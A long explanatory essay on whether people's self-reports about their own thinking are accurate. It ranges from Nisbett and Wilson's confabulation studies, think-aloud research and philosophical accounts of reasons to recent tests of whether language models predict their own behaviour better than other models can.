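They blame the remaining failures on the questions. Nisbett asked participants in the shock experiment why they supposed they had taken more shock than average. A participant could answer by speculating, and may not have realised that the question was about his memory. He also couldn't have remembered why he differed from people in another group, because he hadn't compared himself with them at the time. Readers of the Updike passage had to say how they would have reacted to a version they hadn't read. In most of the studies, the questions also came too late for the relevant thoughts to still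 be in short-term memory.

Ericsson and Simon also point out a neglected detail of Maier's two-cord experiment. The people who didn't mention the moving cord said the solution came to them in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step mentioned the cord. This fits the idea that some people attended to the hint and others used it without attending to it for long. But it doesn't explain why people who had seen the useless hint credited it with helping them.

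Reports made during a task have proved more accurate. In a study by Verplanck and Oskamp, people sorted illustrated cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put about 72% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct or nearly correct rule on only 48% of trials. Guessing can explain this gap without assuming that people knew more than they could say, because someone who doesn't know the rule will still choose the right pile half the time. If people knew the answer on 44% of trials and guessed on the other 56%, they would be right on 44% + 28%, or 72%. Dulany and O'Connell made this correction in 1963. When they repeated the experiment, people sorted the card according to their stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

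That agreement is impressive, but people who have just stated a rule have a good reason to follow it. The defence also risks being circular. If researchers conclude that a person never attended to something just because she didn't report it, no omission could ever count against the model. They need other grounds for saying what she must have attended to, such as the numbers required to do a sum. They can also test the model's predictions about the effects of speaking.

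### Whether speaking changes the thinking

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, tested these predictions with 24 students and four tasks. The students solved anagrams, added three three-digit numbers in their heads, chose the better of two gambles, and completed visual patterns from Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test. Each student did one task silently and another while thinking aloud. On the other two, they worked silently and described their thoughts after each problem.

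Ericsson and Simon's model implies that thinking aloud should not affect accuracy on the anagrams or gambles. It might interfere with the patterns, which people have to translate into words, or with the addition, which already strains short-term memory. Students who thought aloud got 14 percentage points fewer sums right than those who worked silently, but did 20 points better on the gambles. The two groups' accuracy on the patterns did not differ significantly. Those who thought aloud took 22% longer over the gambles and 44% longer over the anagrams.

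The result for the gambles counts against the model. Students had to multiply a probability by a payoff to find the better gamble, and Russo and colleagues suggest that the students may have taken fewer shortcuts when an experimenter was listening. But only six students did each task in each condition, so a few who were especially good at mental arithmetic could have affected the result considerably.

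On every task, the descriptions students gave afterwards differed from those of students who thought aloud. Students who could see only their own answer made 25% fewer statements about the sums than those who thought aloud, and 74% fewer about the patterns. For the sums, they mainly left out the early steps. When students could see the original sum again, they made more statements than those who had thought aloud, 13.3 on average compared with 10.1. They had probably worked through the sum again and reported what they assumed they had done the first time. Russo and colleagues take these differences as signs of forgetting and fabrication, but they had no independent record of what the students had thought. They could only compare one kind of report with another, and thinking aloud had itself made students worse at addition.

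A much larger body of evidence supports Ericsson and Simon's claim that thinking aloud does not change how well people perform. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which could not be distinguished from zero and would account for about a thousandth of the variation in people's scores. People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did significantly better than people who worked silently, as Ericsson and Simon's model predicts. All the procedures tended to make people slower.

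An average near zero can include larger effects on particular tasks. The gain on the gambles and the loss on the sums, for example, would mostly cancel out. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes a study in which thinking aloud raised older adults' scores on Raven's matrices by the equivalent of 11 IQ points but did not help younger adults. Russo and colleagues recommend including a silent group for comparison, which seems sensible. But even if both groups performed identically, this would show only that speaking had not affected performance, and people might still have left out much of what they were thinking.

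### Knowing when one is right

Reports of confidence are easier to check than most self-reports, because a researcher can find out whether a person who says she is sure of an answer is right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence distinguishes her right answers from her wrong ones. It differs from accuracy, which is how often she is right. For example, someone can know a lot about geography but have little idea which of her answers are wrong.

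Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and mark every answer "sure" or "unsure".

| | Right answers marked "sure" | Wrong answers marked "sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 56 of 70 (80%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Ben | 49 of 70 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

Ben is sure of 70 answers and gets 70 right, so his overall confidence matches his accuracy, but he is just as likely to be sure when he is wrong as when he is right. If we pick one of his right answers and one of his wrong ones at random, and count ties as half, he will be more confident in the right one 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. The figure for Anna is 80%.

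This score depends partly on the difficulty of the questions, since it is easier to tell that you are right when the answer is obvious. Researchers therefore often estimate how sensitive a person's confidence would be if it were based on all the evidence behind her answers, and divide her actual sensitivity by that estimate. A ratio of 1 means that her confidence is as sensitive as that evidence allows. People generally do better than chance on such measures, though their ratios are often below 1 and vary considerably between people and tasks.

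Good sensitivity shows that people have useful information about their own performance, but not that they observe the process that produced the answer. Double and Birney distinguish between cues that arise while answering, such as how quickly a solution came, and beliefs people already hold, such as that they have a good memory. An onlooker with a stopwatch could also use the speed of an answer. In memory experiments, people more accurately predict what they will recall if they wait a while after studying before making the prediction. One plausible reason is that by then they can try to recall the material and see whether they succeed.

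Asking people how confident they are can also change what the question is meant to measure. In one of Double and Birney's experiments, people who rated their confidence after each item did better on Raven's matrices than people who gave no ratings. In another, the ratings helped people who already believed they were good at reasoning and made people with little faith in their abilities do worse. This happened even when people rated their confidence about something irrelevant, such as whether two squares were the same colour. The effect weakened when the researchers replaced the word "confident" with "likely". Other researchers have found that confidence ratings have no effect on general knowledge questions, so the problem may be mostly limited to reasoning tests. These findings suggest that confidence ratings partly reflect people's general opinion of themselves.

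### Reports of a single moment

Hurlburt thinks even Ericsson and Simon ask for too much at once. A person who describes her thoughts after working on a problem for several minutes has to retrieve most of them from long-term memory. Hurlburt's participants describe only the moment their beeper sounded, and he doesn't ask them why they had an experience or whether it was typical. He interrupts people, tells them to watch their thoughts and coaches them, none of which Nisbett and Wilson had tried.

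Hurlburt also rejects the idea that thinking aloud captures everything a person is thinking. His participants can take half an hour to describe one second of experience. Some report an image and words at the same time, or the rhythm of a sentence without its words. Nobody could say all that aloud while doing a task. In *Descriptive Experience Sampling, the Explicitation Interview, and Pristine Experience* (2011), he distinguishes his method from the guided interviews used by Claire Petitmengin and others.

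The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that reports of present experience are reliable, even when people are patient and sincere. If you picture the front of your house, you may find it hard to say how much of it is clear at once, or whether the door keeps its colour while you think about the windows. Forgetting or an unnoticed cause cannot explain this difficulty, because you are attending to the image now. He also cites people's mistaken belief that they see a wide area clearly. If he is right, attending to an experience does not guarantee an accurate report of it, which is a problem for Hurlburt and limits how far Ericsson and Simon's model can justify trusting self-reports.

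Hurlburt accepts that people are often wrong about what their experience is like, but he attributes many of these mistakes to assumptions they have never checked. He thinks people can learn to set these assumptions aside if an interviewer questions them carefully about one moment after another. This is a reasonable reply to the example of peripheral vision, since "I see a wide area clearly" may be a general belief rather than a description of any particular moment. It is less convincing for the image of the house, where people try to describe a particular experience and still hesitate.

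The two men's research groups also got very different results about reading. In a 2018 study by Moore and Schwitzgebel, readers reported silently speaking the words about 59% of the time. Hurlburt (2018) puts the figure in his own group's study at about 3%, and calls the difference "shockingly huge". It seems too large to be explained by the choice of readers or texts, so at least one of the methods is probably misleading. Untrained readers may assume that they must be speaking the words, or Hurlburt's interviewers may make people reluctant to claim inner speech unless they are certain of it.

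More training is unlikely to settle this, just as it was unlikely to settle the dispute over imageless thought. An outside measure might help. Ericsson and Simon cite work by Sokolov, who recorded electrical activity in people's speech muscles as they solved Raven's matrices and found more of it on harder items. If this activity rose when readers reported inner speech, that would be some evidence for their reports. It wouldn't be conclusive, since the muscles might be active without the reader hearing anything in her head.

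### What the defence gives up

Suppose the diner had thought aloud while choosing a restaurant. She might have said "four and a half stars", then "the Thai place is nearer", then "I had pasta yesterday". Ericsson and Simon would accept this as good evidence of what she considered and in what order. But they could not tell from it which consideration decided her choice, or whether she would have chosen the same place without the reviews. If she favoured the restaurant at the top of the list without realising it, she would not mention its position.

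The defence works best for her account of how she calculated the tip, provided she gave it at the time or straight afterwards. Hurlburt would also defend her report that her mouth was burning, but that report may be reliable for a different reason. *Introspection, What?* discusses the view that saying "that hurts!" is a more complicated way of wincing, and people don't have to examine their experience before they wince. "I like Thai food" is a generalisation, which she could give without remembering a single meal. None of these methods can show how she recognised the waiter.

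Ericsson and Simon warn that people's motives and reasons may not be available to them "directly or even at all", and Hurlburt leaves "why" out of his questions. Avoiding "why" questions is good advice for researchers who want accurate reports, but it excludes the question the diner's friends are most likely to ask her.

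## The view that self-reports state reasons, not causes

When the diner's friends ask why she chose the Thai place, they may just want to know what is good about it, not what went on in her head. Some philosophers think "why did you do that?" is usually a request for reasons of this sort, and that psychologists misjudge the answers by treating them as hypotheses about causes. On this view, the diner speaks with authority about her reasons because she based her decision on them, and she didn't need to observe herself deciding.

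### What "Why?" asks for

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe built her book *Intention* (1957) around the question "Why?" She held that an action is intentional if the question applies to it in the sense that calls for a reason for acting. A man sawing a plank might answer that he is making a table. If someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank and he says he didn't know it was Smith's, he rejects the question. But he can accept the question and answer "for no particular reason", just as someone asked how much money he has in his pocket can answer "none".

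The man is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, although both descriptions apply to the same action. This distinction gives Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers a defence. A shopper who took the right-most stockings presumably intended to take a good pair and did not intend to take the one on the right. Position may have affected her choice a great deal, but she didn't see it as a reason to choose them, so it could not be her answer to Anscombe's question.

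Anscombe explained the speaker's authority with a shopping list. A man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. If the man's own list says "butter", the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. Anscombe thought our knowledge of our own intentional actions is like the shopping list, because we guide the action and don't have to discover it by observation.

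It is unclear how this could be knowledge. The American philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on a stack of carbon paper to make ten copies but doubts that the tenth is coming through. If it is coming through, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Some philosophers reply that people are entitled to trust their beliefs about what they are doing, as they are entitled to trust their beliefs about their own minds. In *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*, Lam (2023) argues that this reply faces a dilemma, because proving that people have such knowledge is different from explaining how they get it.

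Even if Anscombe is right, her comparison fits some reports better than others. "I'm going to the Thai place" is like an item on the shopping list. "I chose it because of the reviews" describes a choice the diner has already made, so it is closer to the detective's record of what the shopper bought.

### From "do I believe it?" to "is it true?"

If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally look at the sky and consider whether it will, just as people asked for their opinion on legalising marijuana think about marijuana. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed this out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Philosophers call it transparency, in yet another sense of the word, because you answer a question about your mind by answering one about the world.

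The step from "it will rain" to "I believe it will rain" is puzzling because dark clouds are evidence about the weather, not about you. Richard Moran's explanation, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), is that when you decide whether it will rain, you also decide what to believe. As long as your beliefs follow your reasons, you know what you believe once you have reached a conclusion. He contrasts this with a patient whose analyst persuades her that she believes someone has betrayed her. She may accept this because it explains her behaviour, yet see no betrayal when she considers what the person did. She then knows about her belief only as an outsider would, and she can't endorse it.

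Moran also discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. If the gambler treats his resolution as evidence about what he will do tonight, his past gives him good reason to doubt it. But then he is no longer resolving anything, because he has to decide whether to gamble, not predict whether he will. In his *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran asks what is wrong with viewing oneself as a spectator would, and whether doing so evades responsibility. The gambler's case suggests that it is sometimes the responsible thing to do, since a man who knows that he usually gives in should leave his wallet at home.

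Moya (2006), in *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, objects that this account seems inadequate for beliefs people never deliberated about, and circular or regressive for those they did. A regress could arise if you had to know that you believed the forecast before using it to make up your mind about the rain. You would have to make up your mind about the forecast to know that you believed it, and so on.

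The philosopher Matthew Boyle defends a version of Moran's view that avoids this regress. He denies that a belief results from a separate act of deciding. In his view, a person who believes something is already exercising her reason, whether or not she ever deliberated, because she takes it to be true and can answer for it. She also knows implicitly that she believes it, and reflecting only makes this knowledge explicit. The regress can't start because there is no extra step to take. But this argument depends on treating self-knowledge as part of belief itself, which Carruthers would dispute.

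Boyle also limits the view, since he thinks we must know our sensations in some other way. Cortés (2026), in *Knowledge of Truths and Knowledge of Thinks*, therefore counts him among the philosophers who think people know their own minds in more than one way.

A further limit matters more for explanations of behaviour. Evans's step works for beliefs because concluding that it will rain is a way of coming to believe it. Suppose the diner answers "why did I choose this place?" in the same way, by asking herself what is good about it. She remembers the reviews, thinks them a good reason, and says so. But her conclusion now can't change what made her choose it an hour ago. The habit that makes people reliable about their current beliefs may therefore mislead them about their past motives. It would also explain why they answer so readily.

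### What the stocking study tested

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, defends introspection against the stocking study on different grounds. It argues that sceptics are confused in two ways. First, they expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when its proper target is the process itself. If a shopper could accurately report that she felt each pair, hesitated and settled on the last one, her ignorance of what made that pair appealing would not be a failure of introspection.

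The second confusion is between introspection and other ways of answering. A shopper asked about her choice may work out afterwards what must have caused it, or try to remember. If she gets it wrong, the fault may lie in her reasoning or memory rather than in introspection.

Nisbett and Wilson have a partial answer to the first charge. They defined cognitive processes as those "mediating the effects of a stimulus on a response", so for them the influence of position was part of the process. Still, they didn't ask shoppers about feeling the fabric or hesitating, which people might have described well. The second charge is less damaging, because they themselves claimed that the shoppers were reasoning from general beliefs. It applies better to anyone who cites the study as proof that introspection gives wrong answers. If the shoppers weren't introspecting, their mistakes don't show how accurate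 their introspection would have been.

However, if introspection never reveals the causes of a decision, it may be perfectly reliable and still not help someone who wants to know what made her choose as she did.

Antony (2014), in *Degraded conditions*, points out that in many of the best-known studies people had no reason for their decisions. She doesn't think confabulation in such conditions discredits introspection in general, much as misreading a sign in the dark doesn't prove poor eyesight. Her point fits the four identical pairs of stockings, but the nightgowns differed, and position seemed to influence those choices too. Moreover, a person reading in the dark can tell that it is dark, but a shopper who praises the knit of one identical pair has failed to notice that she had no reason to prefer it. She could have said "for no particular reason", which Anscombe would have accepted.

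### Davidson's "because"

Many philosophers influenced by Anscombe's teacher, Ludwig Wittgenstein, concluded that reasons are not causes. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Davidson objected that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The diner knew about the reviews, thought well of them and went to the restaurant, but all of this would be true even if she had gone because it was close to home. According to Davidson, to say that she went *because* of the reviews is to say that her attitude to them caused her to go.

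A claim about a person's operative reason, the one they actually acted on, is partly a claim about causes and can be false. In Davidson's example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner may be wrong about which motive made him do it, especially since one is more flattering than the other. He could be wrong even after careful deliberation, because he could have judged that saving Charles pain was reason enough and still have acted to get him out of the way.

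Davidson later recognised that causation alone is not enough. A climber who wants to be rid of the man on his rope may find the thought so unnerving that his grip loosens. His desire caused the fall, but he didn't let go for that reason. Nobody has found a generally accepted way to specify the right kind of causation. *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* raises the further difficulty that it is far from obvious where beliefs, desires and intentions belong in the processes scientists describe when they model decisions. If nothing in the diner's brain corresponds neatly to "she trusted the reviews", it becomes harder to say what would make her explanation true. An experimenter could still find out whether reviews affect diners' choices without locating any such state.

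In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) distinguishes the possible mistakes by imagining four people who give similar answers. Three choose from identical stockings, and the fourth, Freya, chooses between nightgowns that differ.

| Person | What led to the choice | What the person says | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sylvia | She believed the right-most pair was the brightest | She chose it because it was the brightest | Her belief about the stockings |
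| Roberto | Position | He chose it because it was the brightest | His belief about the stockings and his explanation |
| Swati | Position | It is the brightest, which she offers as a justification | Her belief about the stockings |
| Freya | Position | She chose the nightgown because it was softer, and it was | Her explanation |

Bortolotti thinks most of the real shoppers were like Roberto. On this reading, a shopper who praised the knit of one of four identical pairs was wrong about both the product and her motive. If she was only justifying her choice, as Swati was, she was not wrong about her motive, but her justification was still poor because the other three pairs had the same knit.

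Sylvia is the best case for the philosophers, since she acted on the reason she gives. Yet Bortolotti notes that the pair's position may have produced her belief that it was the brightest. She would then know her reason without knowing why she had it. Anscombe could say that Sylvia knows why she chose the stockings, whereas Nisbett and Wilson would say she has missed the influence that mattered, which was their position.

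People do have authority over which reasons they are prepared to stand by. A shopper who says she chose a pair for its knit ought to be equally happy with a cheaper pair of the same knit, or else withdraw the reason. A judge's written reasons bind her in a similar way. An appeal court asks whether they support the ruling, and lawyers rely on them in later cases, even if she ruled out of dislike for the defendant. She needs no special view of her own mind to commit herself to them, and nobody else can do it for her. But a lawyer who suspects prejudice would do better to compare her rulings in similar cases than to ask her to repeat her reasons.

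People sometimes keep a judgement after the reasons they gave for it turn out not to apply. In a study by Jonathan Haidt that Bortolotti describes, people read about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and feel closer afterwards. Most said this was wrong, and some cited the risk of inbreeding or damage to the relationship, which the story had ruled out. If their judgement had depended on these reasons, they should have reconsidered it once they saw that the reasons didn't apply. However, someone who thinks that incest breaks a moral rule regardless of its consequences may need no further reason.

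### Whether a made-up reason can do any good

Bortolotti argues that confabulated reasons can be useful to the people who give them. In her central example, a company director hires Tim instead of Arya and says that he was more confident and more experienced. In fact, Arya interviewed just as well and had as much experience, and the director chose Tim because of unconscious bias. The director knows whom she chose but is wrong about why, and in explaining her choice she has formed false beliefs about Arya.

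In Bortolotti's view, the explanation also lets the director see herself as someone who decides for good reasons, and it gives her colleagues something to discuss and correct. The director may start to live up to it by paying more attention to experience. "I must have been biased" would be more accurate, but she usually lacks the information to say it, and it would do less for her sense of competence. As evidence that this sense matters, Bortolotti cites research in which people who thought well of themselves persisted longer and planned better. She also cites a 2005 study by Wells and Iyengar, in which graduates looking for work were more likely to get desirable offers if they played down the inconsistency of their preferences.

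This evidence is rather indirect. To show that confabulating helps, researchers would need to compare people who invent a reason with people who admit that they don't know. Bortolotti accepts that "I don't know" can start a discussion just as well if listeners take it to mean that there is an answer to find, but she worries that they may hear it as "I chose at random".

Correction also depends on someone being willing to disagree. In *Confabulation*, an online discussion of Bortolotti's work, the philosopher Elly Vintiadis considers a woman who excuses her violent partner by saying that he had too much to drink. If she tells other people this, they might offer her a different view. But where such violence is common, Vintiadis argues, they are unlikely to challenge her. The director could be in a similar position if her colleagues share her bias. They would agree that Tim seemed more confident,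 and she would become surer that she hires on merit.

Bortolotti herself points out that the director might learn about unconscious bias at a training workshop and refuse to apply the lesson to her own case, because she thinks of herself as an egalitarian. The more her invented reasons have strengthened that self-image, the harder it will be for her to accept the real explanation.

A colleague could at least refute what the director says about Arya by comparing the two CVs. If Tim really had been more experienced, her explanation would have been like Freya's. Bortolotti considers such explanations less harmful because they add no false beliefs about the things chosen, but that also makes them harder to detect. The CVs would support the director's explanation, and her colleagues would have to look at many of her appointments to discover that she was not choosing for experience.

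## Do people and language models know themselves better than an informed observer does?

The director's colleagues could estimate how much weight she gave to experience by reviewing all the appointments she had made. They could then ask both her and an outsider who had read the same files for their estimates. If hers was no more accurate than the outsider's, they would have no reason to think she knew anything about her decisions that was not in the files.

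This comparison is the observer test. It follows Bem's argument that if outsiders give the same reports as the person, there is no need to assume that the person has a "fount of privileged knowledge". Psychologists had usually counted people as aware of an influence if they reported it correctly, but Nisbett and Wilson's definition of awareness also required those reports to be more accurate than the reports of observers who had only a general description of the situation and the response.

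### How the test works

Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a diner to choose between two restaurants, and works out from her choices how much weight, from 0 to 10, she gives each of four attributes. The diner then states the weights she thinks she used, and a friend who watched her choose guesses her actual weights.

| Attribute | Weight in her choices | Her report | Her friend's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
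| Distance | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Price | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Reviews | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Decor | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Every column averages 5. To correlate the diner's report with the weights in her choices, the researcher subtracts 5 from each number in both columns, multiplies the differences row by row and adds the products: (3 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (−1 × 0) + (−3 × −3) = 14. She then divides this total by √(20 × 14), where 20 and 14 are the sums of the squared differences in the two columns, and gets 0.84. The same steps for the friend give 6 ÷ √(20 × 10), or 0.42.

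The diner does better than her friend, although she wrongly thinks that price mattered most to her. The correlation reflects only the pattern of her answers, so she would still score 0.84 if she halved all her numbers. Someone who ranked four attributes at random would get the order right one time in 24, so one diner proves little and researchers average over many people.

If the friend had also scored 0.84, the diner might still have used private information rather than guessed. Two people can agree about the time when one has looked at a clock and the other at the sun. A tie would show only that she could have done as well without private information.

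Whether someone knows herself better than an observer does also depends on what the observer knows and can work out. The friend would be less accurate if he had never seen her choose. A statistician with a full list of her choices would be more accurate than either of them, because the researcher calculated the first column of numbers from such a list.

### Observers who made the same mistakes

The observers Nisbett and Wilson had in mind heard a short description of an experiment and predicted what would happen, without watching anyone choose. For example, the psychologists Latané and Darley had found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants always denied that the others had influenced them, although the researchers asked "every way we knew how". People who had only heard about the experiments also thought that bystanders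 would make no difference.

Something similar happened in the 1977 studies. Observers judged how likely each word pair was to bring its target to mind, and they tended to favour the pairs the students had named as influences. Like the students' reports, the observers' judgements correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. In another study, 75 male students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some had read an assurance that the shocks would do "no permanent damage", which made no difference to their predictions. Most of those who had read it said it had affected them, usually by making them willing to take more. Those who had not read it tended to say it would have had the same effect on them.

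Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that agreement between participants and observers is a confounded test of whether participants have access to their own cognitive processes. An observer asked how she would react may imagine the situation and notice her own response, in which case she is using her own mind as evidence and isn't judging as an outsider. Participants and observers may also both say what they think the experimenter wants to hear.

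These worries are reasonable, but participants and observers made the same mistakes, which is hard to explain if one group had much better information. Two groups can reach the same correct answers from different sources, but if they make the same mistakes, they probably relied on the same source. The observers also matched the participants despite having very little information, which counts against the idea that the participants knew themselves better.

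### The applicant who spilled her coffee

Nisbett and Bellows ran a more systematic test in 1977. Women read a long application from someone who wanted to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. Versions of the application differed in whether they made clear that she was attractive or had excellent academic results, and whether they mentioned a serious car accident or that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The researchers also told some readers that they would meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers answered the same questions without seeing an application. For instance, they said how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

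Nisbett and Wilson expected both groups to be right about intelligence, because people share fairly clear ideas about what indicates it, but wrong about the other qualities. The average reports matched this prediction.

| Quality | Correlation between readers' and observers' reports | Correlation between readers' reports and the real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
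| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

For intelligence, the observers' reports correlated 0.98 with the real effects, so the observers were at least as accurate as the readers. For the other qualities, the observers were about as inaccurate as the readers.

The groups agreed closely, but the accuracy figures are imprecise because each is a correlation based on only five pairs of numbers, one for each factor. For a correlation of 0.14, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.91.

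Averaging can also hide what people know about themselves. Suppose the spilled coffee makes half the readers like the applicant one point more and the other half one point less, and every reader reports her own reaction correctly. The average effect and the average report are then both zero. An observer who says that spilled coffee makes no difference will match the readers' average, even though each reader knew how the coffee had affected her and he did not.

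Smith and Miller reanalysed the data in 1978 and reached the opposite conclusion, that the readers of the applications had clearly had access to their own mental processes. They also argued that Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. But the correlations Smith and Miller found for each person were small, so their reanalysis challenges the claim that people have no access more than the claim that they have little.

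Such a correlation might also have a cause other than introspection. A reader who has just rated the applicant as very likeable may conclude from her own rating that the coffee can't have put her off much, and anyone who had seen that rating could have concluded the same. To test whether she knew more than that, the researchers would have needed observers who had seen her individual ratings, but the observers in this experiment hadn't seen anyone's ratings.

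### A hundred choices between homes

Observers had much more information in the five studies reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), but people still knew their own choices better than the observers did. Of the 1,144 participants, 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers.

In two of the studies, each person made 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and people had to wait seven seconds before choosing. In a third study they chose between real films, described by attributes such as plot and dialogue, and at the end had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. They then reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

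The researchers calculated what people had actually cared about by fitting statistical models to their choices. In the standard model, a home's value is the sum of its scores on the nine attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

The more one home's value exceeds the other's, the more likely a person is to choose it. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone decides this way, and a computer can then estimate the attribute weights that best account for a person's 100 choices. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might go by a single attribute, treat all the attributes she considers as equally important, or consider only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Combining these shortcuts with the standard model gives six possible methods, and only 40% of people used the standard one.

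The reported weights were close to the calculated ones, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. People also said which shortcuts they had used, and 35%, 36% and 47% of them identified their whole method correctly in the three studies, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

Each observer then followed one person from the first study of homes or the study of films. The observer saw all 100 pairs of options, clicked on whatever that person had chosen, and reported the weights and method the person seemed to have used. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy, but the original participants' average correlation was still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers' averages were therefore about 0.63 and 0.32, so they evidently learned a good deal from watching, but less than the participants knew.

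Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. On average they expected a correlation of 0.44, and the highest prediction, made by only three of them, was 0.80. Senior academics were the least accurate, predicting 0.32 on average. Yet the scientists were almost exactly right about how many people would identify their method. They seem to have underestimated specifically how well people know what matters to them.

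### How much the choosers knew

About half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute, which made it easy to report how they chose. Someone who decided early on to always take the larger home, for example, had only to report that rule. With nine attributes, a person who used only one gets a correlation of 1 for naming it correctly and −0.125 for naming a different one. But the result doesn't depend on these people. Without them, the average correlations for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82. In the study of films, where only 15% of people had used a single attribute, the average fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

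The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were making their choices, but didn't tell them they would have to describe the process later. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that this was one of the measures that might make reports more accurate. Since all participants received this instruction, the studies can't show how much it helped.

The table of attributes may have helped more. It listed every influence that people had to report on, and each was something a sensible person might care about. Position, which had influenced the shoppers who chose stockings, was not among the attributes, and the researchers randomised the order of the two homes. The two sets of results are compatible, because people may know quite well how much they care about kitchens while knowing nothing about an influence they would never think of as a reason. Morris and colleagues think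 that influences could be harder to notice when nobody has listed them in a table.

The participants' advantage might also have come from private theories about themselves. A woman who believes she would hate a small home can report that size mattered a lot to her without having noticed anything about her 100 choices. An observer doesn't know that she believes this. The same problem arises with the man who knows that he loathes being slapped on the back.

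Morris and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. If such theories come from a person's background, observers demographically similar to the participant should have guessed better, but they didn't. If the theories come from experience, people with more experience choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they weren't. These results make the explanation less likely, although demographic similarity is a rather crude measure, since two people of the same age, race and gender can easily disagree about small homes. The researchers accept that they have not ruled the explanation out.

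Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, from almost perfect to worse than chance. People who described themselves as introspective were no more accurate than others, and neither were people with higher scores on a reasoning test. Some of this variation may be noise, since each person's correlation depends on only nine weights.

### Testing models against other models

Researchers have more control over the observer when they test language models, because they can train one model on a record of another's behaviour. Felix Binder and colleagues introduced this test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They fine-tuned one model to predict its own responses to hypothetical prompts, and a second model to predict the first one's responses. The first model's predictions were more accurate, even though the second had the same information about the first model's behaviour.

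Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this meets the privileged-access requirement. They add, as Binder's group did, that the model might have predicted its behaviour by simulating it. Suppose a friend asks which animal you would name if someone asked you for one. You can ask yourself the question and report the animal that comes to mind, perhaps a horse. You would probably predict your answer better than your friend could, but you would have learned nothing about why you thought of a horse. A model could likewise begin to compute its response and report a feature of it.

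A model may also seem to have special knowledge of itself because it is compared with models that differ too much from it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) examined this by testing models on judgements about language. According to the summary in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), similarity between models largely explained a model's apparent advantage in reporting on itself. If a similar model can describe it almost as well as it describes itself, the model does not need private information to give its self-reports.

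Computing power matters as well as similarity, and Song and colleagues' definition of introspection accounts for this by limiting the third party's computation. By that standard, the diner's claim to introspection is weaker if someone could estimate her weights better than she can after a quick glance at her choices, but not if that would take a statistician with a computer.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compared models on a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items, which the models must answer without writing out reasoning first.

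| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Word prediction | Say what a given word of its response to a prompt, up to the tenth, will be |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict which option it would choose after reasoning at length |
| Prompt reconstruction | Work out which of five similar questions led to one of its answers |
| Clue-giving | Write clues to a secret word that a fresh copy of itself can guess |

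On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). The clue-giving task does little to separate good models from bad ones, because nearly all scored above 90%.

The observers in this comparison were also much less informed than those of Binder's group or of Morris and colleagues, because nobody had trained them on the behaviour they had to predict. If every model bases its predictions on its own answers, each will be best at predicting itself, just as you would be best at predicting which animal you would name. Naphade and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which models give different answers. This prevents models from succeeding by giving a standard answer, but it also makes a model's own answer a poor guide to another model's.

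For the ethical dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues recorded which option a model chose over ten attempts when it reasoned first. They compared these choices with the model's immediate answer and with its prediction of what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were considerably closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, so the model could not have made these predictions just by reporting its first reaction.

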